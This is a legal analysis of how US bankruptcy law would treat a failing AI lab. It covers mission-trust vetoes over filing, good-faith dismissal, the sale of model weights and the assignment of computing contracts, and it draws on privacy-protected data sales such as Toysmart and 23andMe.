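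King limited the ruling to those facts and declined to say whether vetoes over bankruptcy filings are valid in general. According to Cullens Group's *Legal Note* (2019), the court only assumed that Delaware law allows a charter to require stockholder consent to a petition. On fiduciary duty, Circuit Barrister's *Fifth Circuit* (2018) reports that the court held that a controlling interest in one class of stock does not by itself prove control of the company.

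Macquarie lost a similar dispute in Delaware two years later. It had invested $37 million in the preferred stock of Pace Industries, whose charter required the preferred stockholders' consent to a bankruptcy filing. Pace filed without that consent on 12 April 2020, after the pandemic forced it to close facilities. Willkie (2020), the law firm that opposed Macquarie's motion to dismiss, argued that Macquarie was withholding consent to gain leverage over Pace's lenders.

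Judge Mary Walrath acknowledged that no court had yet voided a veto held by a stockholder who was not a creditor, but said she was "prepared to be the first" (Business Law Today, *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Holds That Minority Shareholder Blocking Rights Are Void*). The company had no realistic alternative to bankruptcy, and she found that the veto would serve only Macquarie (Wilson Sonsini, *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Rules Shareholder Blocking Right to Prevent Corporate Bankruptcy Subordinate*). She also held that a stockholder with such a veto must use it in the company's interests, not its own (Herrick, *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Voids Preferred Stockholder's Right to Block Bankruptcy Filing*, 2020). A bankruptcy judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same court, but a lawyer advising a Delaware lab would have to take it seriously.

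### A mission trust with a veto

| Holder of the veto | Amount invested | Debt owed or claimed | Duty to the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCL (*Lake Michigan Beach*) | None | About $2.6 million | Removed by agreement | Void |
| EIG (*Intervention Energy*) | $1 | About $140 million | None | Void |
| Macquarie's subsidiary (*Franchise Services*) | $15 million | $3 million, to its parent | Not shown | Enforced |
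| Macquarie (*Pace*) | $37 million | None | Yes, the judge held | Void |
| A mission trust | None or a token sum | None | Unsettled | Untested |

A trust that has lent nothing avoids the main objection to BCL's and EIG's vetoes, which was that lenders were trying to opt out of a process designed for all creditors. But it lacks the large investment that persuaded the Fifth Circuit. If Anthropic's Class T share, which has no economic rights, came with a veto over filing, a court might liken it to EIG's $1 unit.

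Whether the trust would breach a duty by blocking a filing is a harder question. Suppose a lab cannot pay its bills, and the trust refuses to let it file because a bankruptcy sale would put the models on the market. A court following Walrath would ask whether the refusal was good for the company. The trust could answer that a public benefit corporation exists partly for its stated benefit, so protecting the benefit protects the company. That is reasonable, but Walrath looked to the best interest of everyone involved, including creditors, and the trust would be asking them to go unpaid.

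Blocking a bankruptcy filing might not keep the models off the market, because a lender with a claim on them could then foreclose and sell them sooner than a bankruptcy court would.

The outcome also depends on where the case is heard. A company can file in the state where it is incorporated, so the management of a lab incorporated in Delaware could choose the court where Carey and Walrath ruled. The Fifth Circuit's decision binds only courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

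A charter would do better to give the veto to a director appointed by the trust, since Barnes accepted blocking directors who owe the usual duties. However, those duties would sometimes require the director to vote for bankruptcy. A promise to a state official not to file would probably not prevent a filing. In the Oregon hotel case, the company had promised a state court that it would not file, and Carey notes that the bankruptcy court held the promise unenforceable.

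### Petitions by creditors

Even a valid veto would not stop creditors from filing an involuntary petition under section 303 of the Bankruptcy Code. If the company has twelve or more creditors, at least three must join the petition. Their claims must not be contingent or genuinely disputed, and must total at least $21,050 more than the value of any collateral securing them. If the company has fewer than twelve creditors, one with a large enough claim can file alone.

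Three unpaid suppliers of a frontier lab could easily meet that threshold. Their task is harder if the lab contests the petition, because they must then show that it is generally not paying its undisputed debts as they fall due, or that a receiver or similar custodian took charge of substantially all its property in the 120 days before the petition. If they fail, the court can make them pay the lab's legal costs, and damages too if they filed in bad faith. This risk helps explain why involuntary petitions are rare.

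The lab's own managers might also try to get around a veto. If the trust blocked a bankruptcy they wanted, they could stop paying undisputed bills and wait for creditors to file an involuntary petition. They might even join the petition themselves if the lab owed them money. Barnes cites a 1993 Florida case in which the court allowed insiders to do this, although the company's governing documents arguably prohibited it. A charter could forbid the lab from consenting to an involuntary petition, as BCL's agreement did, but a court can grant the petition without the lab's consent if the creditors prove their case.

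### Healthy labs and the good-faith requirement

A lab that can pay its debts might still file for bankruptcy to sell its models to a new company that its charter does not bind. The main protection against this is the requirement of good faith. A court can dismiss a chapter 11 case for "cause", and courts treat a bad-faith filing as cause. Stockholders can ask for dismissal, so a mission trust with even one share could do so without a veto over the filing.

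In 2021, a court applied this requirement to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group organised as a New York nonprofit. New York's attorney general had sued to dissolve the association, alleging that its leaders had diverted millions of dollars to personal expenses, and the association then filed for bankruptcy in Texas. Judge Harlin Hale dismissed the bankruptcy case in May. Mayer Brown's *NRA Bankruptcy Dismissed for Lack of Good Faith in Filing* (2021) reports that he found the association had filed to gain an unfair advantage in the lawsuit and "to avoid a state regulatory scheme". The association was in its strongest financial condition in years, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, a professional association. Hale considered the possible harm from the lawsuit too remote to justify a filing, according to Justia's *Federal Judge Dismisses National Rifle Association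 of America's Bankruptcy Case*.

The decision would be a useful precedent if a solvent OpenAI filed to escape its commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It applies less clearly where only stockholders can enforce the limit, because a charter is not a regulatory scheme. Hale left the association free to file again but warned that he might then appoint a trustee. That prospect could deter managers who hope to run the sale themselves.

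The Third Circuit, whose rulings bind the Delaware bankruptcy court, applies a stricter rule. Johnson & Johnson had moved its talc liabilities into a new company, LTL Management, which then filed for bankruptcy. The bankruptcy judge allowed the case because he thought it would pay claimants more quickly and fairly than lawsuits would. The Third Circuit reversed in January 2023, holding in *In re LTL Management LLC* that LTL was not in financial distress, despite its enormous liabilities, and so had no valid bankruptcy purpose. LTL could draw on a $61.5 billion funding agreement with its parent, and Judge Ambro compared that agreement to "an ATM disguised as a contract" (Reorg 2023).

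A solvent lab therefore could not justify its petition by arguing that a bankruptcy sale would be better for everyone. It also could not easily put itself in financial distress in order to qualify. LTL filed again in April 2023 with less funding, and the bankruptcy court dismissed that case too. The Third Circuit (2024) repeated that its case law bars companies that are not in financial distress from bankruptcy.

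To file for Chapter 11, a company must face imminent financial distress but need not be insolvent, according to the summary of the ruling in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *In re: LTL Management, LLC* (2023). Courts decide case by case, and Judge Ambro set no minimum level of distress. LTL's filing failed because the company had enough cash to comfortably meet its liabilities "as they came due for the foreseeable future", as quoted in the institute's *Third Circuit Reverses and Dismisses J&J's 'Baby Powder' Chapter 11 Case*.

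By that standard, Anthropic could not file in Delaware today. Its cash, short-term investments and listing proceeds are roughly three times the purchase and lease commitments due within twelve months. Its much larger long-term commitments would matter more if investors stopped funding it and revenue fell short. A lab with a few months of cash left, no new financing and large computing bills ahead could probably show enough financial distress to file before it missed a payment.

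Courts outside the Third Circuit may not require financial distress, a question Cadwalader (2026) treats as open. They may also disagree about the burden of proof. Barnes placed it on the party seeking dismissal, while in the Third Circuit the company must prove its good faith once someone challenges it.

Once a lab is in real financial trouble, a court is unlikely to dismiss its bankruptcy case because its managers want to escape the charter. The resort in *Lake Michigan Beach* filed specifically to stop a foreclosure, and Judge Barnes still found no bad faith, because the property was worth more than the debt and bankruptcy could preserve the difference.

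## Selling the models and the computing contracts

In a bankruptcy sale, the estate can sell the lab's own property, such as weights it trained itself, under section 363. Contracts and licences are transferred under section 365, which gives the other party more protection and sometimes a veto. A cloud provider or technology licensor may therefore have more say in who the buyer is than the holders of the lab's special shares do.

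Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) reports that there have been "virtually no" bankruptcy cases on AI assets, so predictions rely mostly on cases about older technologies.

### What a lab owns in its weights

The bankruptcy estate gets no stronger rights than the lab had. If the lab trained a model from scratch, the estate gets the files, the training code and any legal protection for them. Copyright covers code that people wrote, but it may not cover weights, because an automated process produces them. Morgan Lewis notes that purely AI-generated content may lack enough human authorship for copyright, and a court could reason the same way about weights. A patent can protect a training method, but the lab would have to publish the method to get one.

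The main protection for weights is therefore trade secret law, which applies only if the information is valuable because it is secret and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Anthropic says its compliance framework for SB 53, California's frontier AI law, covers how it protects model weights. A bankrupt lab could struggle to maintain such measures as its security staff leave. If the weights leaked before the auction, the winner would pay for a model that its competitors could also run. For the same reason, weights that a lab has released to the public are worth little at auction.

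A lender can take a security interest in a model's weights under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The lab signs an agreement describing the collateral, and the lender files a short public notice, in Delaware if the lab is incorporated there. If the lender never files, the estate can usually set its lien aside. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues also cite Article 12 in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*. This newer part of the Code covers digital assets that one person can control exclusively, which suits a crypto token better than weights, because anyone with access to the weights can copy them.

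A lien from before the bankruptcy generally does not cover property that the estate acquires afterwards, unless that property is a product or proceeds of the old collateral. If a lab kept training its model during the case, its lender and its other creditors could dispute who has the better claim to the newest version.

### Valuing the weights and showing them to bidders

The cost of training a model is a poor guide to its sale price. If a lab spent $1 billion on a model two years ago and a competitor could now train an equally good one for $200 million, the competitor should not bid much more than $200 million plus the value of the time saved. An appraiser could instead estimate the model's future revenue after running costs, but that revenue depends on who owns the model and how soon a better one appears.

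A bidder who copied the weights during an inspection would have no need to buy them, so the seller would probably keep them on its own servers and let bidders test the model through an interface. It would have to limit queries because the most likely bidders are competitors, who could train their own models on the answers. Chafetz and colleagues recommend that advisers also examine the model's architecture, the origin of its data and its dependence on other companies' systems. Bidders could see records on these points under a confidentiality agreement, and the winner would receive the weights only at closing. Bankruptcy files are public, but a party can ask the court to keep trade secrets out of them.

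The buyer would want the seller to delete its remaining copies and to hold former employees to their confidentiality agreements. Training data needs its own review, particularly if it includes personal data.

### Assuming, assigning and rejecting contracts

Section 365 applies to unexpired leases and to "executory" contracts, meaning those that neither party has finished performing. The estate can keep or abandon each one with the court's approval. The Supreme Court said in *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (Kagan, 2019) that bankruptcy courts generally defer to that choice.

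Keeping a contract is called *assumption*. Govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 365* requires an estate that has defaulted to first *cure* the default and compensate the other party for its actual financial loss, or give adequate assurance that it will promptly do so. The estate must also give *adequate assurance of future performance*, which usually means showing that it can pay. Courts generally require the estate to take the whole contract, so a lab could not keep a low price for computing and drop its minimum spending commitment.

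*Assignment* transfers an assumed contract to a buyer. The other party must then receive adequate assurance that the buyer will perform, even if the lab never defaulted. The estate can usually assign a contract despite a clause forbidding it, and the other party cannot terminate just because the lab went bankrupt, even if the contract allows that. After the assignment, the estate is not liable for the buyer's breaches.

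*Rejection*, which leaves the other party with an unsecured claim for damages, counts as a breach immediately before the bankruptcy filing.

### Licences that need consent

As an exception, section 365(c)(1) bars the estate from assuming or assigning a contract without the other party's consent if another law excuses that party from dealing with anyone except the debtor. Section 365(f), however, overrides laws that restrict assignment. In *In re Sunterra Corporation*, King (2004) reconciled the two provisions by applying the exception only when the other law forbids assignment because it treats the identity of the contracting party as material. (This is Judge King of the Fourth Circuit, not the Fifth Circuit judge who wrote *Franchise Services*.)

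Intellectual property licences are the most important example for an AI lab. According to *Is Silence Really Golden* (2007), courts have held that a debtor probably needs the licensor's consent to assume and assign a nonexclusive patent, copyright or trademark licence, even if the licence does not mention assignment. The rule for exclusive licences is unsettled.

A licence to use another firm's weights may not fit any of these categories if only trade secret law protects the weights. The rule for patent licences comes from federal law. According to Counsel Stack's *Opinion and Order Affirming Order of Bankruptcy Court*, the California Supreme Court held in 1957 that patent licences were freely assignable under state law. A buyer could argue that state law governs a trade secret licence and allows its assignment. The licensor could reply that it trusted this particular licensee to keep a secret,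 so the licensee's identity was material. The licensor seems to have the better argument under King's test.

Courts also disagree about whether a debtor needs consent just to keep a licence that it could not assign:

| Test | Can the debtor keep the licence without consent? | Can it assign the licence to a buyer without consent? | Courts, according to Morgan Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | No | No | Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits |
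| Actual | Yes, if it does not intend to assign it | No | First and Fifth Circuits |
| *Footstar* | Yes, if management is running the case; no, if a trustee is | No | Bankruptcy court for the Southern District of New York |

The disagreement matters little in a section 363 sale, because the buyer needs an assignment, which requires consent under every test. It matters more if the lab wants to reorganise and keep operating. The Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, and the Ninth, which includes California, both apply the hypothetical test, so a lab incorporated in Delaware and based in California would probably face it. ABI's *The Risk of an Offensive Use of Catapult* explains that in *Catapult Entertainment*, the Ninth Circuit prevented a company from keeping its nonexclusive patent licences over the licensor's objection, although both lower courts had allowed it to.

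Under the actual test, a competitor that could not buy a licence could instead use a chapter 11 plan to buy the stock of the company that held it, so that the licensee remained the same legal entity. *Ninth Circuit Slams Shut the Back Door Access to Patented Technology* describes the concern that a First Circuit decision had opened this "back door" for competitors. An AI lab acquired this way would also keep its charter, unless the plan amended it.

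### Models built on another firm's model

Chafetz and colleagues distinguish a company that has fine-tuned a licensed model, meaning trained it further for a particular use, from one that only has access to a model on the vendor's servers. The first company has weights of its own, but they incorporate the licensor's model, so a buyer may need the licensor's consent to use them. The second has no weights to sell, only a service contract that it may not be able to assign.

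*Sunterra* shows how expensive this can be. In 1997 Sunterra, a resort company, paid $3.5 million for a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to copy and modify a reservation program owned by RCI, a software firm. It then spent about $38 million turning the program into its own system. The contract gave Sunterra ownership of its improvements. Sunterra filed for chapter 11 in 2000, and RCI refused to let it keep the licence.

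Sunterra argued that the contract was not executory because it had already paid for the licence. King disagreed because each company still had a duty to keep the other's source code confidential. A licence to use secret weights would almost certainly contain the same duty. King then applied the hypothetical test and held that Sunterra could not assume the licence without RCI's consent, even though Sunterra did not plan to transfer it.

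RCI had agreed not to withhold its consent to an assignment unreasonably. *Licensee Beware*, published by ABI, explains that this did not help Sunterra, because consent to assignment was not consent to assumption. A federal court in Pennsylvania rejected that distinction in August 2025 in *Crivella*, which Singer (2026) describes in *Monopoly Meets Marketplace*. The patent licence in that case allowed assignment "to a successor in interest". The licensor argued that the estate could not assume the licence without its consent, but the court held that permission to assign could be enough. A lab that builds on a licensed model would be safest with written consent to both assignment and assumption.

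An openly released base model causes less difficulty because the buyer can accept the public licence directly, without needing the estate's copy, unless the terms exclude that buyer. If the licence is private and the licensor refuses consent, the seller may have to leave the licensed technology out, as the trustee did in the Stream TV sale.

### Licensees of the bankrupt lab

The lab may also be the licensor, for example if it gave another company a copy of its weights to run on that company's own servers. If the estate rejects the licence, section 365(n) lets the licensee either treat the contract as terminated or keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood before the bankruptcy. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so weights should qualify.

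A licensee that keeps its rights must go on paying royalties and cannot deduct damages from them. It can enforce an exclusivity clause, but cannot make the estate perform its other promises, such as providing updates or technical support. The rights last for the term of the contract and any extension the licensee was entitled to.

The Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property leaves out trademarks. In *Mission Product*, Tempnology had licensed its trademarks to a distributor and then rejected the contract in bankruptcy. The Supreme Court held 8 to 1 that the distributor could keep using the trademarks. "A rejection breaches a contract but does not rescind it," Justice Kagan wrote, as quoted by Reorg. A company that breached a licence outside bankruptcy could not take back the rights it had granted, and rejection does not let the bankruptcy estate do so either.

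An estate therefore cannot recall copies of a model from its licensees by rejecting their licences. A customer that uses the model over the internet is in a weaker position because it needs the lab to keep running the model. If the estate rejects the customer's contract, the customer will probably have only a claim for damages.

### Data-centre leases, cloud contracts and chips

A lab can get computing power by renting a building for its own machines, buying a cloud service, leasing chips or borrowing money to buy chips. Bankruptcy law treats these arrangements differently, even when the lab uses them for the same work.

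| Arrangement | Payments during chapter 11 | Deadline for the estate to decide | Other party's position if the buyer leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre lease | Rent as it falls due; the court can briefly postpone the first 60 days' rent | 120 days, or 210 with an extension; longer only if the landlord agrees | Takes the space back; capped unsecured claim |
| Cloud service contract | Payment for services the estate uses | Confirmation of a plan, unless the court sets an earlier date | Unsecured claim with no special cap |
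| Chips on a true lease | Lease payments from the 60th day, unless the court orders otherwise | Same as for a cloud contract | Takes the chips back; unsecured claim |
| Chips bought with a secured loan | No lease payments, but the lender can ask for protection against loss of value | None under section 365 | Lien on the chips or their proceeds; unsecured claim for any shortfall |

The short deadline for leases can force a lab to decide whether to keep its data centre before it has found a buyer. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the lease as rejected and the lab must leave immediately. But according to PolicyRisk, the landlord's claim for lost rent is capped at the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the remaining rent, up to three years' worth. A landlord with ten years left at $100 million a year could claim $150 million, plus any arrears. A cloud provider with the same amount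 left on its contract could claim its full loss, normally minus what it could earn by reselling the capacity.

It may be unclear whether the rules for leases of real property apply to a data centre contract. Section 365 counts "any rental agreement to use real property" as such a lease, so a contract for floor space and power in a shared data centre might qualify even if the parties called it a service agreement.

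A cloud provider might invoke section 365(c)(2) to block an assignment. That section prevents the estate from assuming a contract to lend money or provide other financing, and the provider could argue that it extends credit by billing in arrears. That argument would probably fail because, according to the legislative notes, Congress did not mean to cover ordinary contracts for goods or services with payment over time. But the section would cover a provider's separate promise to lend the lab money.

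How leased chips are treated depends largely on whether the lease is a "true lease", which has consequences for both parties, according to SBLI's *Assumption and Assignment of Executory Contracts*. If the lab cannot cancel the lease and can buy the chips for a token sum at the end, a court will usually treat the arrangement as a loan. The estate can then sell the chips under section 363 instead of assuming the lease, and the lender's claim is secured only up to the chips' value. If the lab owes $2 billion on chips now worth $1.2 billion, the remaining $800 million is an unsecured claim. Under a true lease, the estate would have to cure the arrears in full to keep the chips.

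The law is less certain for chips that a lessor has promised but not delivered. A House report on the 1978 Code said a trustee should not be able to demand further property under lease commitments. A later statement on the compromise text said the financing exception covered only cash and lines of credit, not ordinary leases. The later statement is probably the better guide because it describes the version Congress enacted.

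### When a buyer takes the contract

Suppose a bankrupt lab has three years left on a cloud contract and must spend another $6 billion under it. The lab owes $300 million in unpaid bills and $20 million in late charges that reflect the provider's actual loss, so the cure cost is $320 million. A buyer that takes the contract will pay $6.32 billion in all, whether it pays the cure cost directly or the estate pays it out of the purchase price.

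If the same computing capacity would cost $7 billion elsewhere, the contract saves the buyer $680 million, so the buyer should take it. The provider would be better off if the buyer declined the contract, because the provider could resell the capacity for $1 billion more. But the provider cannot object merely because prices have risen.

If the capacity would cost only $5 billion elsewhere, the buyer would waste $1.32 billion by taking the contract and should leave it. The provider would then resell the capacity for $5 billion and claim the $1 billion difference, along with the $320 million already owed. If unsecured creditors receive 29 cents on the dollar, the provider would collect about $380 million on that claim, for a total of roughly $5.38 billion.

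The two sides might still agree on a lower price. DailyDAC's *The ABCs of ABCs, Business Bankruptcy, & Corporate Restructuring/Insolvency* points out that a credible threat of rejection gives the debtor leverage to renegotiate. If moving the model to another provider would cost the buyer $500 million in engineering work and delay, the buyer would pay up to $5.5 billion to stay, and the provider would accept anything above $5.38 billion. Without the moving cost, the buyer would offer no more than $5 billion, which the provider would turn down.

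Whether a buyer wants the computing contract depends as much on its own resources as on the market price. A small lab with no computing of its own may need all the capacity. A technology company with spare data centres may have no use for the contract even at a good price, and it cannot insist on taking only half the capacity.

### The cloud provider's influence over the buyer

A cloud provider cannot ordinarily veto a buyer because of the buyer's safety record or because the two compete. It can insist on payment of the arrears and object that the buyer has not given adequate assurance of future performance. That objection is mainly about money, so it threatens a thinly funded nonprofit more than a large competitor. A mission-minded bidder might lose the computing contract because it could not show that it would meet several years of spending commitments.

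The provider would have a stronger position if section 365(c)(1) applied. Cloud contracts often include licences to the provider's software, and the provider could argue that these nonexclusive copyright licences make the whole contract unassignable without its consent. The buyer would respond that it is mainly buying computing services and the software is incidental. Courts do not appear to have settled this question for an AI lab's computing contract, and even the threat of a dispute could help the provider when the lab is running out of cash.

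Much of the provider's influence comes from outside section 365. The provider can refuse to sell a buyer more capacity than the contract promises, or offer a preferred bidder better terms. It could also bid for the models itself, or sit on the creditors' committee that the seller consults about bids. Anthropic's $111 billion commitment to Google shows how large a single supplier's interest can be. The provider has the least influence over a bidder that can run the model on its own machines.

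A provider could use its influence to favour a careful buyer, but bankruptcy law doesn't require it to. If the computing contract restricts dangerous uses, a buyer that takes over the contract must normally accept those restrictions, although it can avoid them by moving the model elsewhere.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve its weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It wants to be able to make old models available again. Its stated reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests. It also promises to interview models before retiring them and to preserve the records. Claude Opus 3, retired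 on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The promise covers what Anthropic will do while it exists, and its terms do not bind a buyer. A company that sells its assets in bankruptcy usually liquidates soon afterwards, which would end the promise. The sale could also force Anthropic to break the promise before it liquidates, since a buyer paying for trade secrets would want Anthropic to delete its copies.

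Retired models would be at particular risk, because a buyer might want only the newest model, and the estate would then have little reason to keep paying to store the others securely. But Anthropic describes preservation as low-cost, so a buyer might agree to continue it if asked before signing the sale contract.

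## Selling the data: the promise the Bankruptcy Code protects

A buyer of Anthropic's models would not have to keep Anthropic's promise to preserve them, and the same is true of most promises a company makes to the public. In 2005 Congress gave special protection to one kind, the promise not to transfer customers' personal information. That protection is weaker than it first appears, but it is the closest thing in the Code to a rule that would protect a safety promise.

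### Section 363(b)(1) and the privacy ombudsman

The rule applies if a company, in offering individuals a product or service, has told them that it will not transfer personally identifiable information to outsiders, and if that policy is in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing. The estate can then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it with advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman. Before approving a sale, the judge must consider its facts, circumstances and conditions, and must find that nobody has shown it would violate other law.

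The U.S. Trustee appoints the ombudsman, who must be disinterested, at least seven days before the hearing. Section 332 of the Code, which FindLaw reproduces, allows the ombudsman to address the court on the company's policy and on what customers stand to gain or lose. The ombudsman has no veto, and the judge can approve a sale that breaks the promise.

### Toysmart, 2000

Toysmart.com sold educational toys online. Its privacy policy, posted in September 1999, assured customers that their information would "never be shared with a third party". In May 2000 the company announced that it was closing and then offered its customer list for sale. TRUSTe, a nonprofit that had licensed its privacy seal to Toysmart, alerted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law. Toysmart's creditors filed an involuntary bankruptcy petition, and the FTC sued in July to stop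 the sale.

Under the settlement the FTC announced later that month, Toysmart could sell the list only with the whole website, to a buyer in a related market that agreed to follow the privacy policy. The buyer would need customers' consent before using their existing data in new ways. If the court did not approve such a sale or a reorganisation plan within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the data. The commissioners approved these terms by 3 votes to 2. One dissenter, Orson Swindle, argued that "'never' really means never" and opposed any sale.

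The list was never sold under those terms. Judge Carol Kenner declined to set conditions for a sale in advance because nobody had offered to buy the list, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judge Passes on Toysmart*. By then, 44 state attorneys general had intervened to protect about 250,000 customers (InternetNews, *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*). In January 2001, a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, *FTC vs. Toysmart*, 2001). A stockholder who cares about a lab's mission could in principle pay to have its weights destroyed, but the creditors would want roughly what the weights would fetch at auction.

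The American Bankruptcy Institute traces the 2005 rule to Toysmart and to Living.com, another failed online retailer, which settled with the Texas attorney general. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes the FTC's terms as still the template for sales that would otherwise violate a company's privacy policy.

### 23andMe, 2025: the data and the bids

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for chapter 11 in Missouri on 23 March 2025 while facing lawsuits over a 2023 breach in which hackers accessed the personal data of about 7 million customers. It held genetic data from more than 15 million people, along with saliva samples, names, birth dates, family trees and health surveys. Customers cannot change their genomes after a leak, and genetic data also reveals facts about relatives who never dealt with the company. About 1.9 million customers deleted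 their accounts after the filing, leaving roughly 13 million.

In May, seven bidders took part in a three-day auction that opened at $52 million. A committee of independent directors chose a $256 million bid from Regeneron, a pharmaceutical company. The backup bidder, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had created to buy the business. After the auction closed, TTAM offered $305 million. The court allowed a final round starting at that price, Regeneron did not bid again, and TTAM won.

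The buyer that offered extra privacy protections was therefore the highest bidder, by $49 million, so the judge never had to decide whether better privacy could justify a lower price, a choice that a lab's mission might require. The directors had chosen Regeneron in the first auction, when TTAM's bid was $110 million lower.

### The objections and the buyer's undertakings

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. In *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025), their attorneys general argued that the data could be sold only if each customer first gave express, informed consent. They reasoned that the estate has no greater rights than the company had, and that 23andMe could not have transferred the data without consent. They relied partly on customers' common-law rights over their own bodies and data, and partly on state statutes.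 Florida, for example, makes it a crime to sell another person's DNA results without express consent. They also warned that a buyer could adopt the old privacy policy and change it later.

23andMe had asked the court to rule that it did not need an ombudsman. The judge declined, and the parties later agreed to have one. The ombudsman, Neil Richards, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote a report of more than 200 pages, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). He could not conclude with certainty that the sale was consistent with the company's privacy promises or would comply with state genetic-privacy laws.

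Richards recommended that 23andMe obtain separate consent from every customer, partly because of messages from worried customers (The Record, *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*). Alternatively, the buyer could take the data but not use it until each customer agreed. He also wanted the buyer to commit to using the data only in ways consistent with customers' best interests.

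TTAM did not agree to seek consent, but it made other commitments:

- It would adopt 23andMe's privacy policy and permanently keep customers' rights to delete their data and withdraw from research.
- It would obey privacy laws even where they exempt nonprofits.
- It would not share personal information with insurance companies.
- It would accept limits on its own future mergers, bankruptcy transactions and asset sales.
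- It would set up a privacy advisory board and pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring.

White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale* adds that TTAM would refuse donations from people or companies in specified countries.

Many of the states then settled or stopped opposing the sale. One group consented on the condition that Wojcicki funded and ran the buyer and that the data did not move, so its consent would not have covered a sale to Regeneron. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to object.

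Their statutes require consent before a testing company transfers genetic data to another "person" or "third party". The day after TTAM won, 23andMe replaced the direct sale with a deal to move the data into a new subsidiary and then sell that subsidiary to TTAM.

### The court's ruling and the appeals

Judge Brian Walsh of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale on 27 June and gave his reasons in a *Memorandum Opinion*. He held that section 363(b)(1) adds a restriction on sales and does not remove the others. He therefore rejected 23andMe and TTAM's argument that state restrictions on transferring the data no longer apply if a sale is consistent with the company's privacy policy. Under that argument, a company could escape state law by publishing a loose privacy policy.

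Walsh relied on *In re Schauer* (1987), in which the Eighth Circuit refused to let a trustee sell certificates that a farm cooperative had issued to the debtors, because the trustee lacked the board consent that the cooperative's bylaws required. The cooperative had issued the certificates, so its bylaws limited what any holder could do with them. A mission trust could cite *Schauer* in defence of a class vote, since the court enforced a restriction in corporate bylaws, but a lab's charter limits the lab and is not a term of the weights.

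Richards and Walsh differed on which promises counted. Richards had considered everything 23andMe told customers over the years, including repeated assurances that they controlled their data. Walsh considered only the formal privacy policies in effect on the filing date. Since 2007, every version of the main policy had warned that a sale of the company's assets might include customer data. Walsh concluded that the policies did not prohibit this sale and that the Code might not have required an ombudsman.

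A company could exploit this reading by loosening its policy just before it files. Walsh thought the damage would be limited, because state law would still apply and a court could appoint an ombudsman anyway.

Walsh held that a wholly owned subsidiary taking over the business was not a "person" or "third party" under the state statutes, so the transfer to it needed no consent. The sale of the subsidiary needed no consent either, because the statutes do not regulate who owns a testing company. Bloomberg Government's *23andMe’s Genetic Data Sale Shifts Privacy Scrutiny to Buyer* (2025) describes the result as exposing loopholes in privacy law.

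Walsh also declined to impose a consent requirement of his own. 23andMe could have avoided such a requirement by giving TTAM ownership of the company through a chapter 11 plan, without transferring any data. That plan would have cost the estate perhaps $20 million, and TTAM's extra privacy commitments would not have applied.

Walsh rejected the "best interests" commitment because it would require someone to decide what the duty meant, someone with the right to enforce it, and a tribunal to resolve disputes. He said he lacked the power to create all of that. This reason matters more to AI labs because a judge would face the same difficulty if asked to make a buyer develop AI "responsibly".

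The court's *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors’ Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025) transferred the assets free of "covenants" and "restrictions", except that customer data stayed subject to 23andMe's privacy policies. The order also required TTAM to honour its commitments. The privacy promises bind TTAM because the order and the sale contract expressly preserve them.

California tried to halt the sale while it appealed. Walsh refused, finding that lack of standing alone would probably defeat the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Judge Denies California Bid to Pause State Data Transfer* (2025). A district judge and the Eighth Circuit also refused, and the sale closed in July (Paul, Weiss, *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*).

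California dropped its Eighth Circuit appeal in August, as Bloomberg Law reported in *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025). That appeal concerned only the refusal to pause the sale, so it produced no ruling on whether California law required consent. The status of the state's separate challenge in the district court is unclear.

The case is weak evidence that a privacy promise can stop an unsuitable buyer, because the policy allowed the sale and the company's founder was willing to pay the most. *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (Ram, Prince and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that customers may be relieved that the data stayed with familiar leadership, but argues that existing law does not fully protect the data from misuse.

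### A lab's conversations, datasets and weights

Section 363(b)(1) covers less of a lab's data than its wording might suggest. The Code's definition of personally identifiable information includes details such as a name, email address or credit card number that a person gave the company to obtain something for personal, family or household use. Baker Donelson's *Consumer Data Privacy* quotes another part of the definition, which covers information that is linked to those details and would allow someone to contact or identify the person.

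*User conversations* are the most likely to qualify. A consumer's chats are usually linked to an account with a name or email address, and many contain other identifying details. Employees' chats through a business account probably fall outside the definition, although the lab's contract with the employer may protect them. Even for consumers, the rule applies only if the lab's policy forbids the transfer. A policy that allows transfers in a sale of the business, as 23andMe's did, would probably satisfy the rule.

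A competitor might want the conversations as training data. The 23andMe order required TTAM to notify customers before using their data for a new purpose, and to obtain consent where privacy law requires it. A similar term could restrict a buyer that wanted to train on chats the lab had promised not to train on.

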